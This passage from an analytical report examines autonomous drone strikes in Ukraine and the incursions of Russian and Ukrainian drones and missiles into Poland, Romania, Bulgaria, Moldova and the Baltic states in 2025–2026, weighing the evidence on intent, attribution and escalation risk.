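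Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system caused civilian deaths. Her description is careful because it doesn't claim that the software's choice caused the deaths. The headline of Katola (2026), *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, goes further than the evidence supports. The drone very likely had no pilot during its final approach. It could likely choose among objects, but it is unknown whether it had made a choice when it hit the wall.

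### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* made the Ukrainian case public on 10 June 2026. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, co-owner of the drone company Aero Center, who spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London.

By Kokhanovskyy's account, a unit sent ten quadcopters toward the front. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported that they were to fly 3–5 km in about ten minutes and then switch to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched a set area for targets by itself. The drones had no video feed or other link. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’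 drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

The deaths were therefore inferred from what somebody saw afterwards. A reconnaissance drone can film a body or a burnt-out truck, but the film doesn't show which weapon did the damage, and both armies were fighting hard for Chasiv Yar at the time. It is also unclear what happened to the rest of the ten drones. Several may have attacked the same target, attacked nothing, or hit something that the later flights didn't find.

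Kokhanovskyy's part in the test is unclear. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* reports that his present company was not involved but that he claims first-hand knowledge. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* describes the aircraft as his. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, as Gerald Mako points out in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), because its official position rules out such attacks.

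A drone seller has a reason to make his products sound formidable, but less reason to embarrass his government at its own embassy's event. However, officials at the event said that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies, so it may have welcomed a story about a successful test. The test is plausible because the technology of 2024 could do everything described. The reported deaths deserve less confidence. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) treats the whole account as a manufacturer's claim, which seems right.

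AVBrief reports that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial. One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the trial must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. That may be true, but Ukraine's ban would explain the lack of a repeat equally well.

### What an operator still controls

People can limit a drone without a link only before launch. They can decide where it may attack, when, and what kinds of object.

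| | Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Chasiv Yar, about mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | One petrol station | An area 3–5 km away |
| Time | On arrival at the station | During a search, after a flight of about 10 minutes |
| Class of target | Reportedly propane tanks | Reportedly anything found there |
| Software's part | Choosing among objects at the station | Finding and choosing among everything in the area |
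| Reported deaths | Three civilians | Two soldiers |
| Evidence | Wreckage and code | One man's account |

The risk to civilians often depends more on where a drone is used than on how good its software is. Suppose a program recognises 80 per cent of military vehicles, mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones, and attacks every vehicle it identifies as military. On a stretch of front with ten military vehicles and one civilian car, it will attack on average eight military vehicles and 0.01 civilian ones, so about one attack in 800 will be on a civilian vehicle. In a city district with ten military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, the same program will attack on average eight military vehicles and ten civilian ones, so more than half of its attacks will be on civilian vehicles.

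By 2024 few civilians were left in the part of the front around Chasiv Yar, so a good result there, even if every detail were true, would be weak evidence of how drones that choose their own targets would behave near a populated border in a crisis.

As with a Shahed's preset coordinates, the information used to launch the drone may be out of date when it arrives. During a three-hour flight, an army column may leave and refugees may take its place.

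A narrow class of target reduces mistakes, but it protects civilians only if the class is military. The Zaporizhzhia software apparently had a narrow class, but objects of that class stand beside shops and queues of cars. A target class of "everything" is worse in a different way, because it includes medics, soldiers trying to surrender and any Ukrainian who has strayed into the area.

An attack also reveals less about the attacker's intentions when the drone selects the target itself. If people chose the place it flew to, the victim can usually learn something from what was hit. A strike on a petrol station, for example, suggests a campaign against fuel supplies. If a drone searches an area and destroys a radar truck, the commander may have wanted to hit that particular radar or any vehicle, and the truck may have been the first thing the camera picked out. The victim's government could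 then mistake the choice of target for a deliberate signal.

### Crimea, Kyiv and the end of 2026

Ukrainian officials told The New York Times that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths from the Crimean trials had been reported by late August. Crimea has towns and ordinary traffic, so it is a harder test of the software than an evacuated front. Russia also claims the peninsula as its own territory, so it may not treat a mistake there as it would one on the front line.

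Ukraine's public position is more cautious. In October, officers told Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* that people still decided whether to use lethal force, while developers said autonomous weapons were getting close. According to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026), President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has cautioned that AI might take the lead in combat decisions as early as 2027. Soldiers of the Khartiia brigade told 24 Канал in March that their Bumblebee drones, from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, could work with or without a pilot. An observer could not tell from seeing one on the ground which way its crew meant to use it.

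The most serious recent reports concern the jet-powered drones that struck Kyiv in early December. The Financial Times reported that Russia was increasingly attacking the city with drones that detect targets automatically. On 3 December one hit the roof of a shopping centre in the Obolon district and killed at least four people, and another killed one person in an apartment block. Beskrestnov told the newspaper that when such a drone is jammed, its standard program keeps it searching for a target "as long as it has fuel", while a different program makes it strike anywhere.

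If he is right, drones are now searching for targets over a city of millions, which is close to the worst case in the arithmetic above. But his statement describes how the drones are programmed and doesn't establish what a particular drone did over Obolon. A November study of Russian weapons by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, a Ukrainian technology outlet, reports as established that Russia uses drones and missiles that navigate without satellites, lock on automatically and keep homing after they lose the link. It relies on reports from Ukrainian intelligence for weapons that search for and choose their own targets. By December, the evidence for autonomous target selection over Kyiv was substantial but came mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts.

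### No way to call a drone back

A leader can sometimes stop a strike after ordering it, because the crew of a piloted aircraft can turn back and an operator can recall a drone that still has a working link. After launch, nobody could have recalled the drones used in either of the two reported attacks.

The consequences depend on how long the drone is in the air. Suppose country A launches twenty drones at 21:00 against targets in country B, 600 km away. They fly at 300 km/h, so they arrive at 23:00. At 22:00 the two governments agree to stop fighting. When the drones arrive, B's leaders have to decide whether A has broken its word, a commander has disobeyed, or the drones were launched before the agreement.

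Much of this was already true of a basic Shahed and of a ballistic missile, though a missile is in flight for minutes rather than hours. Autonomous target selection extends the problem to attacks on moving targets, which previously needed an operator who could break them off. It also removes A's best remedy, which is to tell B where and when the drones will strike. If A sent its drones to fixed coordinates, B could use that warning to clear the buildings or shoot the drones down. But if A sent them to search for targets, it can name only an area.

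A drone keeping radio silence could still be recalled, since it can listen for a coded order without transmitting. But it would need an antenna, and the Zaporizhzhia drones had none for communicating with an operator. The order would also have to get through B's defensive jamming. A timer would be more dependable. The crew could program a drone to stop searching after ten minutes and crash in an empty field. The attacker would then lose a drone that might still have hit something, and the programs Beskrestnov described do the opposite.

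### No operator's video

When an ordinary FPV drone hits the wrong target, the pilot was usually watching its video feed, and someone has often recorded it. The government that launched the drone can find out fairly quickly whether the crew obeyed orders, made a mistake or lost control, and it can show any recording to the other side. A silent drone sends nothing back, so its own government may know only where the crew told it to go and what to look for.

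Mako argues that drones without a data link may leave so little evidence that violations become harder to verify and easier to deny. Zaporizhzhia is a partial exception. The attackers had no video, but the victims' side recovered a readable computer containing terrain images and a list of target types. It may have learned more about the drone's instructions from this computer than it would have from a wrecked FPV drone. This depended on luck, since some of the Molniyas failed to explode, and on the lack of encryption, which Russia could easily add.

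With a complete record, investigators could tell apart the explanations that matter in a crisis. A programmed course that ended at the building would point to an order. If the course ended at a depot two kilometres away and the software then detected the wrong object, that would point to a software error. A jammed rudder would point to a malfunction. But the warhead may destroy the record of the final seconds, and the attacked state holds whatever survives, so the attacker can call it a forgery.

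The attacker also needs to know whether its weapons work. The analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska (2026) cites in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, argues that Russia attacked Kyiv by day to calibrate its guidance software, using footage that residents posted to see where the drones had hit. He estimates that Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at the city in daylight within 48 hours. He infers the motive from the pattern of the attacks, and a wish to frighten people would also explain the unusual timing.

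The drone that damaged the German embassy on 2 December hurt nobody there, but Germany summoned the Russian ambassador. Germany didn't need to know whether an order, the software or the navigation was the cause, because Russia had sent the drone into central Kyiv in any case.

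## Russian drones over Poland, September 2025

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, more than 30 Russian drones entered Polish airspace during an attack on Ukraine. Russia was not at war with Poland, so the Polish government had to judge whether Russian crews had sent the drones there or lost control of them.

The drones were simple and apparently had only the autonomy of a basic Shahed. No public evidence suggests that any of them could choose a target, and most carried no explosives.

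### Seven hours of incursions

Russia launched 415 drones, 42 cruise missiles and a ballistic missile at Ukraine that night, according to the Ukrainian air force (The Aviationist, 2025). The first drone entered Polish airspace at about 23:30 and the last at about 6:30 (The War Zone, 2025).

On the first morning, Poland's defence minister said radars had tracked between 11 and 20 objects, according to European Pravda's *Polish defence minister estimates number of drones entered Poland* (2025). Prime Minister Donald Tusk reported 19 breaches and later 21 drones. People kept finding wreckage in fields and woods for months. The total eventually passed 30 drones at 27 sites, according to *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026), the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's account of the criminal investigation. Governments therefore chose their response using a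 count that was about a third too low.

Most of the drones were Gerberas, cheap Russian decoys. Investigators traced them to mobile launchers in Russia's Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod regions and in occupied Ukraine. Accounts of their routes conflict. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) reported Tusk's statement that they came mainly from Belarus, but the investigators found that only a few had crossed Belarus. *Russian UAVs violate Polish airspace amid massive strike on Ukraine* (Massa, 2025) described 8 to 14 drones arriving from the area around Lutsk in western Ukraine.

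Some of the drones flew until they ran out of fuel. One came down at Mniszków, 300 km from the Belarusian border, and another near Elbląg, close to the Baltic. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone fell on a Polish military base near Warsaw* (2025) reported that a Gerbera drone also landed on a Polish territorial defence base.

Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s took off to intercept the drones, supported by an Italian radar aircraft and a Belgian tanker, while Poland closed four airports. Poland's operational commander ordered the crews to shoot down only drones that might pose a threat. They destroyed three or four, at most about one in eight. At least three of their missiles came down without hitting a drone, one on a farm plot, one in a forest and one on a house.

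### What hit the house at Wyryki

The house, in the village of Wyryki-Wola, belonged to a retired couple. The owner said a drone had torn through the roof. Michigan Public's *Poland says it shot down Russian drones that violated its airspace* (2025) used a press photograph the same day with a caption that attributed the damage to debris from a downed drone. On 12 September Marcin Bosacki, a deputy foreign minister, showed a picture of the house at the United Nations as an example of what Russian drones had done.

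| Account | What hit the house | Who fired it | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reports and Bosacki, 10–12 September 2025 | Drone or its debris | Russia | |
| Rzeczpospolita's sources, a week after the incursion | AIM-120 missile | Polish F-16 | Did not explode |
| Lublin prosecutors, 10 September 2026 | AIM-9X missile | Dutch F-35 | Exploded on the house |

The first correction, which Meduza (2025) relayed, was right that an allied missile had done the damage but wrong about the aircraft, the type of missile and the explosion. Even the Polish military did not know at first whose missile it was, because the F-16 and the F-35 carry the same types. Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026) describes how investigators identified it.

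wPolityce.pl's *I po sprawie! Rakieta walnęła w dom, a śledztwo umorzone* (2026), from a partisan site hostile to Tusk's government, quotes the prosecutors' statement at length. The pilot fired on the operational commander's explicit order, under procedures meant to protect populated areas from approaching drones. The explosion damaged the property of three families but hurt nobody, and the prosecutors found no crime. They called the damage an unavoidable side effect of a rapid response, as hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026) reported.

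They have not said publicly whether the missile missed or malfunctioned. The Polish news site Onet, citing its own sources, reported that the missile turned downwards almost immediately after launch because of a technical fault. In either case, people chose the drone as the target and the missile failed to reach it. The strike was an accident but not a misengagement, because the pilot attacked what the commander meant to attack.

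Bosacki later said he had learned from the media, after his UN appearance, that a missile might have been responsible. wPolityce.pl called the episode a gift to Russian propaganda. That judgement comes from a political opponent, but the mistake did give Moscow one accurate reason to question Poland's account of a real incursion.

### Probing, jamming or careless routing

Russia may have sent the drones deliberately to see how Poland and NATO would react. Ukrainian jamming or spoofing may instead have taken them off course. Or Russian crews may have planned decoy routes over western Ukraine with little concern for where the drones would end up.

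The number of drones is the usual argument that the incursion was deliberate, but it is much weaker evidence against a shared fault than against thirty separate ones, which it rules out. If each of the 415 drones had a 1 in 200 chance of straying into Poland, independently of the others, about two would be expected to do so, and the chance of 30 or more would be practically zero. But such errors need not be independent. One spoofing transmitter can deceive every drone that passes it, and a crew can load one bad route into dozens of drones.

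The drones' paths make a single jamming fault less plausible. It would have had to affect drones for seven hours, on routes through both Ukraine and Belarus, and scatter them from the Lublin region to the outskirts of Elbląg. Several jammers might have done this, but planned routes explain the spread more easily.

Careless routing is consistent with the drones' empty fuel tanks and missing warheads. Lviv and Lutsk are both less than 100 km from Poland, and a decoy has no target to dive on, so it may keep flying until it runs out of fuel unless its route ends in Ukraine. Carelessness explains the scale of the incursion less well, because only a few Russian drones had entered the airspace of Ukraine's neighbours in three and a half years of war, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Poland downs multiple Russian drones after ‘huge number’ enter its airspace overnight* (2025).

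Russia's representative told the UN Security Council that the drones used that night had a range of no more than 700 km and could not have reached Poland. The wreckage disproves this. One drone came down at Mniszków, nearly 800 km in a straight line from the nearest corner of the Bryansk region. If 700 km was the normal range, somebody probably gave that drone extra fuel. Jamming could not account for the extra fuel, which would suit either a flight into Poland or a decoy meant to circle over western Ukraine for hours.

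Some of the drones carried SIM cards from Polish mobile operators. The cards could let a drone send data through Polish phone masts, which suggests that somebody expected the drones to come within range. However, Polish cards can also roam on Ukrainian networks. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express had pointed to Polish and Lithuanian cards in Russian drones found two months earlier.

The best evidence for an accident comes from Belarus, Russia's ally, which warned Poland during the night that drones were approaching. The head of its general staff said that jamming had sent them off course and that Belarus had shot some of them down. A state taking part in a secret test of Polish air defences would hardly have warned Poland. But Russia may not have told Belarus about such a test, and Belarusian radar could show where the drones were going but not the route their crews had programmed. The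 warning is also weak evidence about drones that arrived directly from Ukraine.

Government statements are weaker evidence because each suited the government that made it. Poland needed help from its allies, and its operational command called the incursion an "act of aggression" the same morning, in a statement that MILMAG (2025) published in English. Tusk insisted that the incursion was no mistake. Moscow called the accusations groundless and offered talks with the Polish defence ministry. President Donald Trump, who was trying to broker an end to the war, told reporters on 11 September that the incursion could have been a mistake.

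The Lublin District Prosecutor's Office announced on 8 October 2026 that it had closed its investigation of both the incursion and the military response (*Aktualności Prokuratury Okręgowej*, 2026). It closed the incursion part because it could not identify who had ordered and directed the attack, though it never doubted that the drones were Russian. Its finding on the motive is secret, but according to Rzeczpospolita, the investigators lean towards the view that the incursion was a deliberate operation to test Polish procedures and make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles.

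That is the most likely explanation, and jamming alone is the least likely. Large-scale carelessness remains possible, and the two could overlap. For example, a commander might not order an incursion but still route dozens of decoys along the Polish border and accept that some could cross it. The routes stored in the drones' autopilots could settle much of this question. If investigators recovered any, they have not published them.

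### Article 4 and Eastern Sentry

On 10 September Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty. Any member can request them when it believes its territory, independence or security is under threat, and the consultations do not commit any member to act. Poland did not invoke the stronger Article 5, which treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. The War Zone reported that NATO did not change its military posture at first.

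The Security Council held an emergency meeting on 12 September but did not vote. The same day, NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an open-ended operation to strengthen air defence along its eastern border. Denmark, France and Germany were the first to offer additional aircraft. NATO now took collective charge of dealing with intruding drones, which member states had previously handled individually. Poland also restricted air traffic along its eastern frontier.

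NATO did not attack the launch sites or take up an appeal from Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, for neighbouring countries to shoot down drones and missiles over Ukraine. Shooting them down there would have stopped some before they reached Poland, but NATO crews would have been fighting Russian forces inside the war zone even on nights when nothing was heading for NATO territory.

The shootdowns over Poland were the first time NATO aircraft had engaged potential threats in allied airspace. Novaya Gazeta Europe called the night the most direct confrontation between NATO and Russian forces since Turkey shot down a Russian warplane in 2015. One of that plane's crew died, and Russia imposed economic sanctions on Turkey. Russia lost only drones over Poland, so it had no deaths to avenge, and it could not admit the loss without contradicting its claim that the drones could not have been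 there.

### The missile at Przewodów

Poland had already faced a more dangerous incident. On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile exploded at an agricultural company in Przewodów, a village near the border. It killed two men and destroyed a building and a vehicle weighbridge, according to an official reply to the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament. Citing an American intelligence official, the Associated Press reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, and President Zelenskyy blamed Russia.

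The missile came from the S-300 air defence system, a Soviet design that both Russia and Ukraine use, so its make did not show who had fired it. Within hours, President Joe Biden said that its flight path made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, said that the missile had most likely come from Ukrainian air defence, and the White House (2022) said it had seen nothing to contradict him. Poland dropped the idea of asking for Article 4 consultations.

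In September 2023 the Polish prosecutor general said an expert opinion had shown "categorically" that the missile was Ukrainian, according to Ukrainian News' *Polish Prosecutor General says it was Ukrainian missile that killed two people* (2023). Prosecutors later suspended the case because Ukraine had not cooperated, Amru reported in *The investigation into the fall of the rocket in Pshevodovo was suspended*.

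At both Przewodów and Wyryki, a missile fired in defence against a Russian attack fell on Polish civilians, and people first blamed Russia. In 2022 the main question was who had fired, which tracking data could largely answer in a day. In 2025 Poland knew almost at once that the drones were Russian, but it could not establish whether they had flown where Russia intended. Radar tracks are much less help with that question.

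### How doubt about intent affects a response

Poland's government said it was sure the incursion was deliberate but still asked only for consultations, so uncertainty can't be the whole reason for the restraint. Nobody had died, most of the drones were unarmed, and NATO had good reason to avoid a war with a nuclear power. But doubt made it harder to agree on a stronger response. If the American president thought the incursion might have been a mistake, Poland was unlikely to win support for retaliation, but extra patrols made sense whatever Russia had intended.

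Buchanan Ponczek and Linnainmäki (2025) warned in *Russia's drone incursions* that a weak response would embolden Russia. If doubt reliably leads to restraint, an attacker has good reason to create doubt, for example by sending unarmed decoys across a border during a larger raid on a neighbouring country.

In a worse crisis, the same doubt could push a government towards war. Suppose it believes an incursion like this is five times as likely if its rival is about to attack as it would be otherwise. If it had put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent, the drones would raise that to about 5 per cent. If the rival had already massed troops and the estimate stood at 30 per cent, the same drones would raise it to 68 per cent. In Schelling's first example, a state did better to strike first once the chance of an attack passed 50 per cent. These figures are invented, but the drones' effect depends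 heavily on what a government feared before they arrived. Russia and Belarus were about to hold the main phase of a joint exercise, Zapad 2025, but it involved about 13,000 troops by Belarus's count, which gave Poland little reason to expect an invasion.

Deaths would also have changed the response, even if an allied missile had caused them. If the AIM-9X had killed the couple in Wyryki, Poland might have told the Security Council in good faith that a Russian drone had killed two of its citizens. The first correction came only after a week, and by then a government might have made threats it could not easily withdraw. More dangerous weapons have since come down in Poland. *Russian missile struck Poland during large-scale attack on Ukraine* (Knox, 2026) reported a cruise missile in July 2026, and *Russian missiles that fell in Poland were only weeks old* (Vivdych, 2026) reported more in November.

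The risk of escalation also depends on where a drone lands. The Gerbera that came down on the territorial defence base did no damage. If an armed drone had hit an air-defence radar while others were still crossing the border, Polish commanders might have taken it for the start of an attack and had only minutes to decide how to respond.

The other side's statements can make the worst interpretation more or less credible. Belarus warned Poland while the drones were still in the air and offered an explanation that Poland could at least check. Russia, which had launched them, said its drones could not have reached Poland, so it offered no innocent explanation for the wreckage there.

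## Stray drones across Eastern Europe in 2026

Drones from the war in Ukraine entered at least six other countries in 2026. NATO pilots, who had mostly watched such drones in earlier years, began to shoot them down.

### How a drone strays

An autopilot steers by comparing the drone's measured position with its planned route. If spoofing makes the receiver place the drone 10 km east of its true position, the autopilot turns west to compensate. The drone ends up 10 km west of its route, even though its engine, wings and computer are all working normally.

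Many long-range drones fly at about 180 km/h, so they travel about 30 km in ten minutes on a false heading. A heading that is wrong by 10 degrees takes a drone about 5 km off its route in that time, and one that is wrong by 90 degrees takes it the full 30 km.

Plain jamming tends to cause errors that build up more slowly. A drone that has lost its position and only holds a compass heading cannot correct for the wind, so a crosswind of 36 km/h pushes it 6 km sideways in ten minutes.

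Navigation errors that would seldom affect another country over central Ukraine matter more on the Danube, where Ukrainian ports face Romania across a river only a few hundred metres wide in places. At 180 km/h a drone covers 50 metres a second, so one that dives ten seconds late comes down half a kilometre further on, possibly in Romania. Some incursions there involve no navigation error. A Russian crew may plan an approach over the Romanian bank, or Ukrainian gunners may hit a drone whose wreckage then falls across the river.

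Map matching could prevent many of these errors, but it would also make each remaining incursion look more suspicious. If 1 drone in 200 strays across the border by accident and 1 in 4,000 crosses on purpose, about 5 per cent of incursions are deliberate. If map matching cuts straying to 1 in 2,000 and nothing else changes, the deliberate share rises to a third.

The effect may be weaker around Romania, because map matching works badly over water and the drones there often fly over the Black Sea or the Danube delta. The country that finds the wreck also has to work out whether the drone had a map-matching system.

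### A Ukrainian drone over Estonia and a Russian one in Galați

In May 2026, Romanian pilots flying from Lithuania as part of NATO's forces there shot down a stray Ukrainian drone over Estonia.

Ukraine had no reason to attack Estonia. Allied officials have suggested that Russian electronic warfare sent Ukrainian drones off course, according to ABC News' *Russia's escalating strikes in Ukraine increasingly spilling into NATO, Romania says* (2026), which also lists cases in Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Bulgaria. If the officials are right, Russia may not have intended to cause the incursions, since jammers that protect its own Baltic ports would have the same effect.

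The shootdown was not a misengagement if the pilots meant to destroy an intruding drone regardless of who owned it. They had good reason to, since a stray drone with a warhead is equally dangerous to the people below whether it is Ukrainian or Russian.

On 29 May a Russian drone carrying explosives hit an apartment block in Galați, a Romanian city on the Danube, and injured a mother and her child. Russian crews had sent it to attack Ukraine, but it went astray, according to ABC News' *Romania scrambles F-16 jets and downs a suspected Russian drone* (2026), an Associated Press report. People decided to send armed drones against targets close to a NATO country, but there is no evidence that anyone chose the building as a target. It is unclear what diverted the drone.

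### Romania starts to shoot

Until the summer of 2026, Romania had responded to incursions by scrambling jets, collecting debris, putting up shelters near the border and protesting to Moscow. In 2025 it passed a law allowing its forces to shoot down drones, despite strong opposition from nationalist parties, but it refrained from using the law at home. Then, from 24 July, Romanian F-16s shot down three drones in three days, as ABC News' *Romania shoots down stray drones from Ukraine war after years of incursions* (2026) reports.

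Two F-16s under NATO's operational command took off from the Fetești air base in response to the third drone. One destroyed it at 10:13 a.m. on Sunday over Romanian territorial waters near the Danube delta, where wreckage was unlikely to hurt anyone.

Investigators identified one of the earlier two as a Shahed type. On Monday Romania's foreign ministry summoned the Russian ambassador, showed him pieces of a drone and gave a member of the Russian mission five days to leave the country. The embassy replied that Russia "has never directed and does not direct combat drones" to Romanian territory, which would not rule out a drone straying there by accident. It also called the accusation "completely unfounded" and promised to respond to the expulsion. It offered no explanation and did not admit that the drones were Russian.

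The Romanian military analyst Radu Tudor thought the injuries in Galați were "a kind of psychological trigger". He suspected that NATO had previously agreed not to respond with firepower because of the danger of escalation, and that its attitude had now changed along with Romania's. Galați seems to have been only part of the reason, since Romanian pilots had already fired over Estonia, under NATO command, and eight weeks passed between Galați and the first shot over Romania.

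Russia was also attacking targets near the Romanian border about three times as often as in 2025. It had not responded militarily to the shootdowns over Poland in September 2025, which weakened the main argument for holding fire. Romania and Poland had bought Merops, a system that launches small interceptor drones.

NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, described a general shift in 2026 from air policing to air defence, stretching from the Black Sea to Finland (B.T., *Nato-lande er uenige om nedskydning af droner over Ukraine*, 2026). In air policing, fighters fly up to an intruder, identify it and escort it away. This works if the intruder has a pilot, who can see the fighter and turn back, but a drone on autopilot flies on, so the fighter's crew can only follow it or shoot it down.

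Even so, by 17 August pilots had shot down only four of the at least 23 drones that had entered Romanian airspace that year. Pricop (2026), in *Defence Ministry*, put the number shot down at six by 19 October. By then Spanish F-18s were also shooting down drones over Romania, and the pilots had an alert about every two days, according to Voxeurop's *An alert every two days*.

### What Romania's counts say about intent

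Romania recorded 23 incursions in 2026 up to mid-August, more than the 18 it recorded from 2022 to the end of 2025. The increase could mean that Russia had begun sending drones into Romania on purpose, or that it was attacking the Ukrainian side of the river more often and the same share of drones was going astray. The defence ministry's figures can be used to compare these explanations.

| | All of 2025 | 2026, to 17 August |
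|---|---|---|
| Russian attacks near the border | 28 | 54 |
| Finds of drones or fragments in Romania | 16 | 27 |
| Finds per attack | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Finds rose roughly in line with the attacks, which fits the idea that more attacks simply produced more strays. The comparison is rough because attacks vary in size and a single drone can leave several pieces. But the ministry reached a similar conclusion, telling ABC News that all the fragments it had analysed were Russian and that it could not conclude that Russia was deliberately trying to hit places in Romania.

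The incursion counts are not fully consistent. In late July the ministry reported 33 incursions since the start of the war, according to Agerpres' *MApN* (2026). BlackSeaNews (2026), citing the same release, places 18 of them in 2026, which leaves 15 for the earlier years instead of 18. Finds rose to 44 by 19 October. Air-policing missions reached 42 by mid-August, more than in all previous years of the war combined.

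Public alerts grew even faster. Romania's deputy prime minister said in November that 422 of 466 drone alerts had come in 2026, according to *Romania reports 422 drone alerts in 2026 in major escalation* (2026). The number of alerts depends partly on how readily the authorities warn people, so it is a poor guide to how many drones crossed the border.

Russia can be at fault for the increase even without a deliberate campaign. On 12 August NATO's ambassadors declared that Russia bore "full responsibility" for the violations in Romania and Poland, and that these showed its "increasing tolerance for risk" (Dumitrescu, 2026, *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish airspace*). They blamed Russia without alleging that it aimed at NATO. That seems right for Romania. Nobody has shown that Russia chose any target there, but Russian commanders kept ordering attacks beside the border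 after years of seeing drones cross it.

### A Ukrainian decoy in Bulgaria

On the morning of 8 August a drone exploded in a field in Bulgaria, about 100 metres from the Romanian border. Prime Minister Rumen Radev said it was probably a Maya, a Ukrainian decoy. A Romanian gas compressor station stood about 200 metres from the explosion, and a Bulgarian one on the Trans-Balkan pipeline stood about a kilometre away (Institute for the Study of War, 2026).

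A suspicious government could have taken the incident for a failed attack on the gas supply. The size of the explosion would have supported that view, because Bulgaria's defence minister judged that the drone had carried a significant amount of explosives, though it is unclear why a decoy carried any. But the minister also said there was no reason to think the incident was intentional, and Ukraine's foreign ministry said Ukraine had not deliberately targeted Bulgaria.

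Bulgaria's trust in Ukraine probably mattered more than the physical evidence. If a Russian decoy had exploded in the same field, its distance from the compressor stations would have been no better evidence of intent, but far more people would have inferred intent from it.

### Moldova's few options

Moldova lies between Romania and Ukraine and belongs to neither NATO nor the European Union. It cannot ask for consultations under NATO's Article 4, and allied fighters do not patrol its skies. Russia has also kept troops for decades in Transnistria, a breakaway strip of Moldovan territory, which gives Moldova's government another reason to avoid a confrontation.

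Moldova counted 39 Russian drone incursions in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 17 in all of 2025 (Zoria, 2026, *Moldova counted 39 Russian drone incursions in eight months*). The monthly average rose from about 1.4 to almost five. President Maia Sandu said that five years were not enough to undo three decades without air defence.

On 24 September four drones entered Moldova during a Russian attack on Ukraine, and one exploded beside a farm. Police provisionally identified it as a Gerbera with a camera, the first of its type found in the country (Thomas, 2026, *Russian attack puts three countries on alert*). The camera may have been for map matching, sending pictures to an operator or steering at a target, and the police identification does not show which.

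This Gerbera exploded, as the Maya in Bulgaria had, whereas most of the drones over Poland in September 2025 did not. Radar operators in 2026 can therefore no longer assume that a drone they recognise as a decoy is harmless.

Moldova recorded 20 air incidents in November, the most of any month that year. Pirv (2026), in *Republica Moldova a înregistrat în noiembrie cele mai multe incidente cu drone*, counts 12 unauthorised overflights, four overflights that ended in explosions on the ground and four discoveries of fragments.

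Moldova can do little more than track the drones, warn its people, protest and gather wreckage. This makes it unlikely to start a larger conflict by firing, and there is no risk of a Moldovan missile missing a drone and hitting a house. But its people have no protection from the drones, and Russian planners have one less reason to route them around the country. Moldova's restraint is weak evidence that states can tolerate incursions indefinitely, because Moldova has had no choice.

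### Missed and withheld shots in November

In the early hours of 11 November, a drone flew from Belarus into Lithuania, crossed briefly into Poland, returned to Lithuania and then left for Latvia. NATO jets identified it near Kaunas, Lithuania's second city, but did not fire because it was above an urban area. They later tried twice to shoot it down and failed, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026). At least one missile missed, and its remains came down in the northern district of Biržai. Three other drones had stayed on the Belarusian side of the Lithuanian border and headed toward Latvia.

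The pilots did not know whose drone they were shooting at. Its type was still unknown later that day, and a military official said something might have disrupted it during a large Ukrainian attack on Russia the same night. It could have been a Ukrainian drone that Russian jamming had sent west. The fact that a drone came from Belarus therefore does not prove that Russia launched it, although in a worse crisis many people would probably assume it did.

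Suspected weather balloons from Belarus added to the confusion. Euronews' *‘A restless and difficult night’ in the Baltics* (2026) reported dozens of sightings. Landings at Lithuanian airports were restricted after reports of balloons, disrupting the journeys of about 470 passengers. The head of Lithuania's crisis centre called the night probably the most restless in the country's history.

Poland faced a more dangerous intrusion on 20 November, when three Russian objects came down in the south-east of the country during a large-scale Russian attack on Ukraine. The Polish defence ministry first identified them as two missiles and a jet-powered drone. All three were in fact Kh-101 cruise missiles, as Meduza explains in *Bloomberg* (2026), its summary of the news agency's reporting. A Kh-101 can carry a warhead of several hundred kilograms, far more than a Shahed. Jet-powered drones are likely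 to make such misidentifications more common, because they fly more like cruise missiles than the older propeller-driven drones do.

The missiles fell while European troops were holding exercises for a possible post-war mission to Ukraine. They might have been a warning, or the timing might have been a coincidence, since Russia often attacks western Ukraine. It is unknown whether the missiles flew where their crews had programmed them to go.

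On the night of 23 November a Russian drone briefly entered Poland. The operational command tracked it on radar and gave permission to shoot it down. The drone then turned east, and the command decided to hold fire because falling wreckage might hurt people (ABC News, *Russian drone flies into Poland during overnight strikes on Ukraine, Warsaw says*, 2026). The turn could have been programmed or a correction after an error. The commanders did not need to know which, because the drone was leaving and they had time to change their minds.

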